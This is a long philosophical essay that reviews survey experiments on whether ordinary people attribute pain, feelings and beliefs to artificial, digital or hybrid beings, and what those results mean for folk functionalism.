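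A copy like this that lacked subjective experience would be a philosophical zombie, the subject of Frankish's *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* (2022). The lukewarm ratings suggest that some participants thought their own duplicate might be something like such a zombie. *Lay perspectives on the physical and non-physical nature of consciousness* reports similar doubts in a survey that asked the same questions about consciousness and digestion. People generally treated digestion as physical but were divided over consciousness, and those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul were more likely to consider consciousness non-physical.

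The wording probably encouraged these doubts. Participants who read about the physical duplicate were told that the scientists would be unable to copy a non-physical soul or mind, if people have one. The android story had no such caveat. The caveat may have lowered the physical duplicate's ratings and so hidden part of the android's disadvantage. It should have affected religious participants most, but Sytsma and Snater found no significant correlation between religiosity and ratings of the physical duplicate's pain (ρ = −.07) or consciousness (ρ = −.06).

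### People who exist only in a computer

A digital human has no body outside the computer. In 2024 Carter Allen and the psychologist Lucius Caviola ran an online study in which 400 Americans read that future computers might simulate people completely, including their bodies, brains and mental activity. They also read that the simulated people would have the same mechanisms as biological humans and therefore the same capacity for suffering and pleasure. Participants rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales where a typical human counted as 100. The average ratings were as follows.

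| | Intelligence | Capacity to suffer | How bad it is to harm one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 57 | 87 | 84 |
| Digital human | 77 | 54 | 44 |

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, sums this up by saying that people attribute about half as much sentience (the capacity for good or bad experiences) to a digital human as to a biological one. The digital human lost 23 points for intelligence and 46 for suffering, although the description implied it should lose none. Each group had about 200 people, so the difference between the two losses is far too large to be due to chance. Digital humans also scored higher than chimpanzees for intelligence but far lower for suffering.

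This is the clearest separation so far between a cognitive ability and a feeling in beings that share a human's inner organisation. But people call a chess program intelligent without thinking that it believes anything, so the intelligence rating may reflect what a digital human could achieve more than what goes on in its mind.

The ratings for suffering also show that many people refused, to very different degrees, to accept what they had read. If the answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would have been about 29. It was 36.5, so many people must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. People were divided, as they were about Huebner's mixed beings, and the average doesn't show this.

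Allen and Caviola concluded that people care less about digital humans mainly because they doubt that digital minds can be sentient, not because they consider digital suffering less important. In their statistical model, each extra 10 points for capacity to suffer went with 6.5 extra points for how bad it would be to harm the being, while 10 extra points for intelligence went with only 1.2.

These figures support the weaker conclusion that doubts about suffering account for roughly half of the gap between how bad it seemed to harm digital humans and chimpanzees. Digital humans scored 34 points lower for suffering, which predicts a gap of about 22 points, and their higher intelligence would reduce that to about 20. The actual gap was about 40. Doubts about suffering could account for more than half of it, because imprecise ratings make a relationship look weaker than it is. They could also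 account for less, because people who don't care about digital humans may rate their suffering lower for that reason. Allen and Caviola called for more research to separate doubt about sentience from prejudice against digital beings.

Some participants then had a short conversation with the language model GPT-4o, which argued that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological one. Afterwards, their average rating rose by 10 points for suffering and by about 4 for intelligence, though some of them may just have given the answer they thought was expected.

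### Emma

Ali Ladak and Caviola came closest to testing the human-CPU again. Their *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports one main experiment and four smaller ones, with 3,455 participants in total. An earlier version was titled "Digital Sentience Skepticism". Caviola described the main experiment in an interview for *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an episode of PRISM's podcast on machine consciousness.

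More than 1,000 Americans imagined working for a company in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a video call. She was warm, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. They learned only afterwards that she was an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human. They then rated the extent to which she had real feelings, from 0 to 100, and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. Each group of participants read one of six versions of the story. The second through fifth versions each added something to the one before, while the sixth gave Emma a new history but kept the experts' agreement and the emotional bond from earlier versions.

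| What the version added | Emma's average rating, as Caviola described it |
|---|---|
| Human appearance and behaviour in one call | Slightly above ChatGPT, far below the ant |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Higher, but still far below the ant |
| Daily contact for a year and a strong emotional bond | A little higher, still below the ant |
| Her mind is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
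| A robot body that nobody could tell from a human one | Level with the ant |
| She was a human friend until chips replaced her neurons one by one | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The exact brain copy raised Emma's ratings, so people gave some weight to inner organisation. A strict functionalist should have rated her about as highly as a human from that point on, but participants' average ratings were far lower.

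"Level with an ant" may sound lower than the ratings people gave. Speaking from memory, Caviola put the ant at "maybe 45", ChatGPT at about 10 and the human close to 100. If he remembered correctly, Emma with a copied brain and a robot body scored near the middle of the scale, not far from the digital humans' 54 for suffering. Her average also combines very different ratings, since Ladak and Caviola found that many people rated the more advanced versions of Emma very low while others rated them very high.

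In the last version, Emma has a human body with a chip in her skull, like the human-CPU. She also shared a childhood with the participant, has kept her old memories, and repeatedly confirmed during a gradual operation that she felt the same. This version raised ratings more than any other change, but it changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which one mattered.

An earlier version of the study, set in 2200, suggests that the human body alone was not enough. Caviola reports that it included a "cyborg" Emma with a biological body and a chip holding an exact digital copy of a human brain. She scored no higher than an Emma with a robot body, and both remained at about the level of an ant. In Huebner's pain experiment too, a human body with a processor did not score significantly higher than a robot body with one. Emma's human past is therefore a plausible reason for the larger rise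 in the later study, though a direct test would have to vary only her past. This explanation would fit Huebner's suggestion about Deckard in *Blade Runner*, that people who already care about someone do not stop caring when they learn that he is artificial.

The experiments can't show whether people attribute thinking and feeling separately, because participants rated only one thing. In the earlier version, they rated how far Emma had "real feelings, emotions, desires, and other internal mental states", which combines phenomenal and intentional states in one question. Somebody who gave Emma a 10 might have been certain that she had beliefs and desires but no feelings, or might have thought she had no mind at all. A second rating, such as whether she believes that her colleagues like her, would have made it possible to test the difference.

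Participants may also have had a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on what Emma is made of. They learned that she was designed to behave and express feelings like a human, so Block's doubt about machines built to mimic people is relevant to her. It applies more strongly to the first three versions than to the fourth, whose copied brain explains her behaviour much as an ordinary person's brain explains theirs. However, many participants in the earlier study said her lack of biological features was a key reason for their answers.

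### How many people think a computer could ever be conscious?

In the same interview, Caviola said that only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle, but he did not name a source. The nearest published figures come from the earlier version of the Emma study, in which 44 per cent said that AI could never have feelings, 31 per cent were unsure and 25 per cent considered it possible. The 23 per cent may be an updated result from the same project.

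If so, it leaves out the people who were unsure, and it would be wrong to conclude that the other 77 per cent consider AI consciousness impossible. Other surveys have found less scepticism. Caviola cites a 2023 survey by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis in which 38 per cent thought sentient AI possible, 38 per cent were unsure and 24 per cent thought it impossible. Participants in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* rated how likely it was that a computer could ever become conscious on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and their average rating was 2.28.

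People seem more open to the idea when they estimate probabilities. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view on the world, and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. The median estimates were a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would have it by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance that none ever would. (The 25 per cent in the Emma study is a share of people, not an estimated probability.) Other participants named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and their median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2050. They could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made their forecasts too early.

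Americans give AI a better than even chance of experience by 2100 but put Emma, in the same year, level with an ant or lower. These answers are compatible, because a person can expect that some machine will eventually feel something and still doubt that a particular colleague on a video call does. But Emma's experts all agreed that she was conscious, and someone who took the forecast seriously should have given their agreement a good deal of weight.

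Chatbots may have made people slightly more willing to credit machines with minds, but the evidence is thin. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) introduced a survey in which average ratings of AI minds rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, according to the Sentience Institute. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of consciousness, although the median rating was only 16 out of 100. The University of Waterloo reports that heavier users gave higher ratings, but people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may simply use it more. In 2025, Ladak and Caviola's participants rated ChatGPT's feelings at only about 10 out of 100. The questions differ too much for the two scores to show a trend, but neither suggests that using chatbots has convinced most people that a computer can feel.

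## Do the answers refute folk functionalism?

Folk functionalism implies that people who think two beings have the same inner organisation will attribute the same feelings to them. Huebner's participants were less willing to attribute pain to David when he had an artificial part. That counts against folk functionalism only if they thought his inner states had the same causes and effects as an ordinary man's. If they assumed that a processor or a steel body left some of those causes and effects out, they could have doubted his pain and still been functionalists.

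Even a clear refutation would affect only analytic functionalism, the version about what everyday words mean. On The Brains Blog, Eric Thomson asked Mark Phelan why philosophers should care what untrained people think about the mind, when the same people aren't even good at physics. John Schwenkler answered that the word "analytic" marks the theory as a claim about everyday meaning. A philosopher can drop that claim and still hold that pain is a functional state, as psychofunctionalists do.

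### Material and function may have changed together

Phelan's *Attribution functionalism* (2026) objects to the key experiments behind the embodiment hypothesis, the claim that people ascribe feelings only to things with the right kind of biological body. Across two studies, he argues that the versions that gave a being a more suitable body also led readers to infer that it could do more. Higher ratings for feeling may therefore reflect the extra abilities and not the body. Phelan concludes that researchers have hardly any convincing evidence left against what he calls "extreme attribution functionalism", the view that what people think about a being's functions is the only thing that directly ("proximally") determines whether they ascribe feelings or any other mental state to it.

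The word "proximally" allows material to have an indirect effect. Someone might reason that steel has no nerves, that without nerves nothing registers an injury, and that David therefore feels no pain. This reasoning starts from the material, but its last step is an inference from function to feeling. The embodiment hypothesis implies that material also has a direct effect, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what David's inner states do.

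Overall ratings can't separate these two possibilities. Suppose researchers ask people whether David feels pain and whether he has an inner state that works the way pain does in an ordinary person.

| | Think he has a state that works like pain | Of these, agree that he feels pain | Of the others, agree that he feels pain | Agree overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man | 95% | 85% | 15% | 82% |
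| Man with a processor, if only function matters | 41% | 85% | 15% | 44% |
| Man with a processor, if material matters directly | 95% | 45% | 15% | 44% |

The overall figure for the ordinary man is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815, or about 82 per cent. I chose the numbers so that the last column would match Huebner's results for the human-brain and the human-CPU.

In the second row, people apply the same standard to both men, but fewer of them think the man with a processor meets it. In the third row, nearly everyone thinks he meets it, but many still deny that he feels pain. Only the third row would contradict folk functionalism. Huebner's questions fill in only the last column.

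Sytsma and Machery had raised a similar problem about companies, and they distinguished between abstract and concrete functional roles, which also applies to robots. A company could fit an abstract description of depression as a fall in activity after a setback, but not a concrete one that includes insomnia. They thought it was at best an open question which kind of role people have in mind.

Pain also has an abstract role, in which injury causes a state that makes a creature protect itself, and a concrete one that includes sweating, tears and a clenched jaw. A robot body could fill the abstract role but not the concrete one. People who think of pain concretely would still be functionalists of a sort, because they would accept anything that sweated and wept for the right reasons. But they would often give the answers that the embodiment hypothesis predicts, so the two views become harder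 to tell apart as the role includes more bodily detail.

Huebner makes a related complaint about Searle's stories of minds made of beer cans or water pipes. He thinks they may not make the parallels in functional organisation clear, and that their appeal suggests little more than a failure of imagination. If unclear functional organisation can explain why people deny understanding to Searle's machines, it might also explain why they deny pain to David.

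### What "behaves like a human" leaves out

This objection applies less to Huebner's design, because all four Davids behave alike. But behaviour is only the outer part of pain's role, which also includes inner effects such as anxiety, according to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A reader who learns that David behaves like a human can infer that he would pull his hand off a hot stove and complain. To do so he has to detect the heat, so his behaviour implies some kind of damage signal. But it doesn't imply distress, because a processor might trigger the complaint directly, much as a smoke alarm sounds without feeling anything.

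Each artificial part invites a different doubt:

| Being | Do injuries send signals to the controller? | Does the controller respond with distress? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-brain | Yes, through nerves | Yes |
| Human-CPU | Probably, since the body has nerves | Doubtful |
| Robot-brain | Doubtful, since the body has no ordinary nerves | Yes, if signals arrive |
| Robot-CPU | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A scratch on an artificial leg doesn't hurt its owner. Readers may have doubted that the David with a robot body and a human brain feels pain because they pictured him as a man with artificial limbs all over.

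These doubts would produce the pattern in Huebner's averages. Pain requires both a signal from the body and distress in the controller, so either artificial part should lower the ratings, and both should lower them most. Being happy about getting what one wants depends little on the skin, so a robot body should lower ratings of happiness less than ratings of pain. However, this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the difference between pain and happiness for the robot bodies may be due to chance. People who think of pain as located in a limb would give similar answers.

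The case where David has a robot body and a human brain is the hardest for a functionalist. If he really behaves like a human, he flinches when somebody cuts his arm, so some signal must reach his brain, which should respond as human brains do. A reader who thought this through would conclude that David has a state that plays the whole role of pain, yet only 9 of 23 participants agreed that he felt pain. A functionalist can reply that most readers don't think a short story through this carefully. That is plausible, but it needs evidence, such as answers to a question about whether David's arm can send signals to his brain.

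Richer outward behaviour doesn't seem to be enough for people to attribute pain to a robot. Sytsma reports that he and Machery described the simple robot Jimmy either with or without a face that changed expression on a monitor. Participants tended to deny that Jimmy felt pain in both versions. This counts against the view that people just need to see a human-looking feature. It counts less against functionalism, because a face on a screen adds a way to display distress without obviously giving Jimmy the capacity for it.

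A better story would describe what happens inside David, but describing him as distressed would already attribute a feeling to him, and participants who doubt that machines feel would doubt the story. Lewis's method of replacing mental words with variables could avoid this problem. The story could explain that damage to David's skin puts him into a state that interrupts whatever he is doing, makes escape his first priority, and leads him to avoid the same danger later. Participants could then say whether the state is pain. Describing the full role would take many more sentences, and, as McLaughlin and Rose warned, the idea of a functional duplicate is hard to convey.

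Phelan reports on The Brains Blog that people are willing to attribute phenomenal states to robots when the robots are described in a way that brings functionalist assumptions to mind.

### A ghost who gets angry

Phelan and Wesley Buckwalter, who defended analytic functionalism in a 2012 paper, ran a ghost study in which they took away a being's body rather than giving it an artificial one, but kept the causes and effects of its states. People ascribed happiness and anger to the being as readily as when it had a body.

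This result contradicts the embodiment hypothesis as its defenders usually state it, because a ghost has no biological body. It also led Phelan and Buckwalter to re-examine earlier studies. They argue that many of these had failed to control for function, and they concluded that folk functionalism was probably the best explanation of the combined results.

But the ghost case is weaker evidence for functionalism than it is against the rival view. Many people believe in souls or know the idea from stories, and may think that a man's anger belongs to his soul and so can survive his body. Someone who thinks this way would attribute anger to the ghost but might deny it to a processor, however closely the processor's states matched the causes and effects of anger. A functionalist would treat the two alike. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to describe a machine's inner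 states as fully as the ghost's and compare the ratings.

Phelan and Buckwalter's ghost result is also compatible with a narrower embodiment hypothesis, limited to bodily sensations. The result concerns two emotions, and people who locate pain in the body could accept that a ghost is furious but not that he has toothache. The narrower hypothesis would need a separate explanation for why a processor lowered agreement that David felt happy.

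### Why didn't belief fall as well?

Defenders of the embodiment hypothesis can reply that doubts about function should have affected belief too, since functionalists hold that a belief also has characteristic causes and effects. If participants suspected that a processor had few inner states, they should have doubted David's beliefs as well as his pain. Instead, they granted him the beliefs almost as readily as they did an ordinary man.

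Knobe and Prinz offer an explanation of this contrast in *Intuitions about consciousness*. They argue that people can think about whether something has a mental state from a functional standpoint or a physical one. On their account, people can judge David's beliefs by what he does, but also want to know what he is made of before they grant him pain.

The reply assumes that people who doubt a machine's functions would doubt all of them, but their doubts may well be selective. People see computers store facts and do sums every day, but they have little reason to think that a computer minds being damaged. Someone who cared only about function could therefore be confident that David can do arithmetic but unsure whether he feels pain.

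Sytsma and Snater's study of copied people offers some support for the idea that people doubt machines have certain mental states but not others. Participants rated the android lower than the flesh copy for pain, but not for understanding English, having memories, or experiencing sights and sounds. People expect computers to process language and store data, and cameras and microphones give a machine an obvious way to take in sights and sounds. The ratings fit popular assumptions about what machines can do better than they fit the philosophical distinction between phenomenal and other states.

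Embodiment theorists have stronger evidence in the same study's pain ratings and in Ladak and Caviola's study of Emma. The android ran a perfect simulation of a human brain, and one version of Emma had an exact digital copy of one. Participants still attributed less feeling to them than to a biological being. If participants believed what they read, a missing function can't explain the difference.

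It is less clear that they did believe it. "Simulation" and "digital copy" can suggest an imitation of the original. Searle remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. A participant who understood the words this way might think the android contains a description of distress and not a state that does what distress does. The embodiment theorist would then need to show that participants still doubt the android feels when they confirm that the copied states have real effects on what it wants and does. Huebner's data can't settle the matter either, because his tests did not confirm that attributions of belief fell less than attributions of feeling.

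### Evidence for pain and what pain is

Thomson doubted that an experiment would prove folk functionalism even if it showed that only function affected people's answers. He asked whether Phelan was confusing evidence for a mental state with what constitutes it. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash. People might likewise use injuries and cries as evidence of pain, but think that pain itself is a feeling.

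The distinction also weakens the case against folk functionalism. Every creature that people are confident can feel pain is made of living tissue, so they may treat tissue as good evidence of pain without thinking that it is part of what pain is. If so, a low rating for a processor would show what they regard as evidence of pain without settling what they mean by "pain".

Thomson illustrated his point with a grandmother whose stomach hurts. He thought she would say that it hurts because of how it feels to her, not because her state plays an abstract causal role. She might also feel pain in an arm she lost in a war. She would agree that tissue damage usually causes such experiences and that they are unpleasant, but in Thomson's view she would treat these facts as secondary to having the pain.

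Lewis could accept most of this. A person may recognise a friend by his walk without thinking that the friend is a way of walking. Similarly, the grandmother may recognise her pain by its feel even if the state she recognises is the one that fills pain's role. Phelan added that people needn't be able to state the theory that guides their judgements. So the grandmother's failure to mention causes and effects doesn't refute Lewis.

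Her example does show a limit of the surveys, though. Huebner and Phelan asked people about somebody else's mental states. Participants couldn't check these by introspection, so they had to rely on outward evidence, such as behaviour, circumstances or material. Their answers might therefore look functionalist even if they all thought of pain as Thomson's grandmother does.

Thomson suggested that people might have two separate conditions for ascribing pain, one functional and one experiential, each of them sufficient. Phelan would then have to show that people regard the two as the same thing. To test this, Thomson proposed asking people whether their experience of a red sunset would become an experience of toe pain if it made them jump around clutching a toe. He predicted that people would still tell the two experiences apart, whatever their causes and effects.

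Phelan agreed with the prediction but denied that it was a problem for him. He thinks people regard pain as physical damage, and the experience of pain as a state that represents damage. An experience that represents a sunset would not represent a damaged toe merely because it made someone jump. This account also fits Reuter's evidence that many people accept that pains can be unfelt or hallucinated, since damage can go unnoticed and an experience can represent damage that isn't there.

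However, the answer makes Phelan's theory less purely functionalist. He told Thomson that "qualitative states are not simply functional states on our proposal", because what they represent matters too. Thomson replied that representation might itself be defined by how a state relates to its inputs, which would bring back the functional definition and his original worry about how pain feels. Phelan said he didn't want to define representation in purely functional terms and was inclined towards some form of externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on things outside the mind.

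Sytsma has a related explanation for the robot Jimmy. He argues that people take colours and pains to be qualities of things outside the mind. They think there is red in the room for Jimmy to see, but no pain in his body for him to feel. If they also thought a steel arm had no pain in it, the robot-brain would get lower pain ratings even from people who were sure that his brain could have experiences. His score would be weak evidence about whether consciousness needs a particular material. The human-CPU has flesh that can be injured, so doubts about him would have to concern the experience itself.

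### Would Lewis's Martian feel pain?

The lower pain ratings Huebner found are consistent with at least three views of the artificial Davids, and each view leads to a different judgement about Lewis's Martian, who has hydraulics instead of nerves.

Some people may think pain requires a particular material. If they think it requires neurons, they should deny that the Martian is in pain, even though his inflating cavities distress him and make him try to stop the pinching. That would contradict Lewis. But if they think it requires only living tissue, they may attribute pain to the Martian because he is alive, and so agree with Lewis for a reason he rejected. This is a real possibility, because Venus flytraps got high ratings in McLaughlin and Rose's studies, where being alive may have counted for more than being built like an animal. A manufactured Martian would therefore make a better test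 than a living one.

Other people may treat an artificial part as a sign that some function is missing. Lewis's story describes the Martian's distress and his efforts to end it, which should reassure them, so they would say that he is in pain. They would say the same about the human-CPU if they learned as much about his processor. Huebner's results would then not be evidence against folk functionalism, however large the drop in the ratings.

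People may also be unsure, and about a quarter of those who read about the two mixed beings chose the neutral midpoint. They may be unsure because they don't know enough about what goes on inside David. If so, the details in Lewis's story should let them decide whether the Martian feels pain. But if their concept of pain doesn't cover such cases, they will remain undecided even after hearing everything about him.

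Lasting indecision would be a problem for Lewis. He wanted to define pain using only platitudes that are common knowledge, so people who know that the Martian satisfies them all should be able to reach a verdict. Lewis could answer that people don't always see what follows from things they know, just as a chess player who knows the rules may miss a checkmate. This would be more convincing if the inference were long, but it is a short step from knowing that a state does everything pain does to calling it pain.

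Huebner's participants may not all have thought alike, since a group containing some people of each kind would give divided answers much like his. One way to distinguish them would be to ask what else they would like to know about David before deciding. Questions about sensors and distress would suggest a concern with function, while questions about whether any part of him is alive would suggest a concern with material. People who wanted no further information and still chose the midpoint would be the most likely to have a concept of pain that doesn't settle the case.

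### Is the everyday idea of belief functionalist?

Huebner also concluded that ordinary people are functionalists about belief. A referee objected that this went beyond his data. Huebner acknowledged that establishing it would require showing that people agree something has beliefs whenever it has the right computational organisation. Four versions of David and two mathematical beliefs are too few to show that.

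Huebner replied that other studies had found people ascribing beliefs to humans, other animals, robots, supernatural beings and groups. He felt this variety warranted his conclusion, but allowed that future research might find contexts in which people do place biological limits on thinking. He also stressed that such data are not evidence about whether thinking really has biological limits.

In one study he cited, Gray, Gray and Wegner found two dimensions of mind. Theriault and Young (2014) explain that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear. Forming a goal isn't the same as having a belief, but it is hard to see how something could pursue complex goals without any beliefs about how to reach them. This supports Huebner's claim that people don't restrict thought to living things.

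The evidence from groups is weaker. *Thinking things and feeling things* (Phelan, Arico and Nichols, 2013) presents evidence that people usually understand statements about a group's mental states as being about its members. Someone who says that a company believes its profits will rise may mean that its managers believe it. On that reading, the statement is no evidence about whether people would ascribe belief to an unusual system, because the managers have ordinary human brains. Phelan and his colleagues use the same point against the embodiment hypothesis, whose defenders had relied on the contrast between what people say about a company's thoughts and what they say about its feelings.

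Huebner mentions unpublished work by Arico and others, but it doesn't settle this. Participants rated sentences from 1 ("figuratively true", as in "Einstein was an egghead") to 7 ("literally true", as in "Carpenters build houses"). They tended to treat sentences that attribute non-phenomenal mental states to corporations, such as "Some corporations want tax cuts", as literally true. But that sentence can be literally true because the people who run the corporations want tax cuts, so participants who read it literally need not think the corporation has a mind of its own.

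The fact that people ascribe belief to many kinds of being also does not show that they do so because of how those beings are organised. People who credit God with thoughts presumably have no opinion about how God's mind is organised. They may think that anything that acts intelligently has beliefs.

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there are no objective grounds for thinking that people regard beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. He thinks recent experiments fit better with Gilbert Ryle's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. If Curry is right, participants granted the four Davids the same beliefs because all four behave alike, regardless of what happened inside them. Ordinary people would then be closer to behaviourists about belief than to functionalists.

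Huebner's design can't separate these views, because it never varies inner organisation while keeping the material the same. A suitable comparison would involve two robots with identical processors and behaviour, one that works out its answers and one that looks up every response in an enormous stored list. A functionalist would expect people to hesitate to say the second robot had beliefs once they understood how it worked, while on Curry's view they would have no such reason to hesitate.

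### Is 2+2=4 too easy?

The equal belief ratings also depend on what people think believing a simple sum requires. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, 2013) reports four studies on the common philosophical assumption that anyone who knows something also believes it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel had already found that a fair number of people disagree. Murray and his colleagues propose that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent.

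If Huebner's participants used "believe" in that way, his test was harder to pass than it looks. A pocket calculator might count as knowing that 2+2=4, but a David with a processor would have to accept it in some sense to believe it. Participants who agreed that he believed it would have credited him with a real attitude towards the sum.

They may have meant much less. In *problematizing b condition on knowledge* (2013), Schwitzgebel contrasts his demanding notion of belief, which involves a wide range of behaviour, with several weaker conditions philosophers have proposed for knowledge. He and Myers-Schulz suggest that a person who knows something must be able to act on the stored information. Buckwalter and his colleagues suggest that knowledge requires belief only in a "thin" sense. A processor that stores a sum and gives the right answer would seem to satisfy both conditions.

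If believing something only means storing a fact, the belief ratings can't help the embodiment hypothesis much. Its defenders use them to show that participants had no general doubts about a processor's functions. But a participant could think that David can store a fact and still think that he has none of the worries, wishes and fears that give pain most of its role. So comparing pain with belief gives us almost no evidence about whether material matters apart from function.

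Using a more complicated belief would help, but many complicated beliefs come with feelings. Someone who believes that his wife no longer loves him will usually be sad, so people who deny that David feels sad might also deny that he has the belief. A better choice would be the belief that the bridge on his way to work is closed, which has many causes and effects but involves little emotion. It would lead him to leave home early, take another road and warn a colleague, and he would be surprised to see cars crossing the bridge.

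Researchers could check that participants understood how David's inner states work, then ask about both that belief and pain. If people granted the belief equally to all four Davids but still denied pain to those with artificial parts, a missing function would no longer be a good explanation for the denial.
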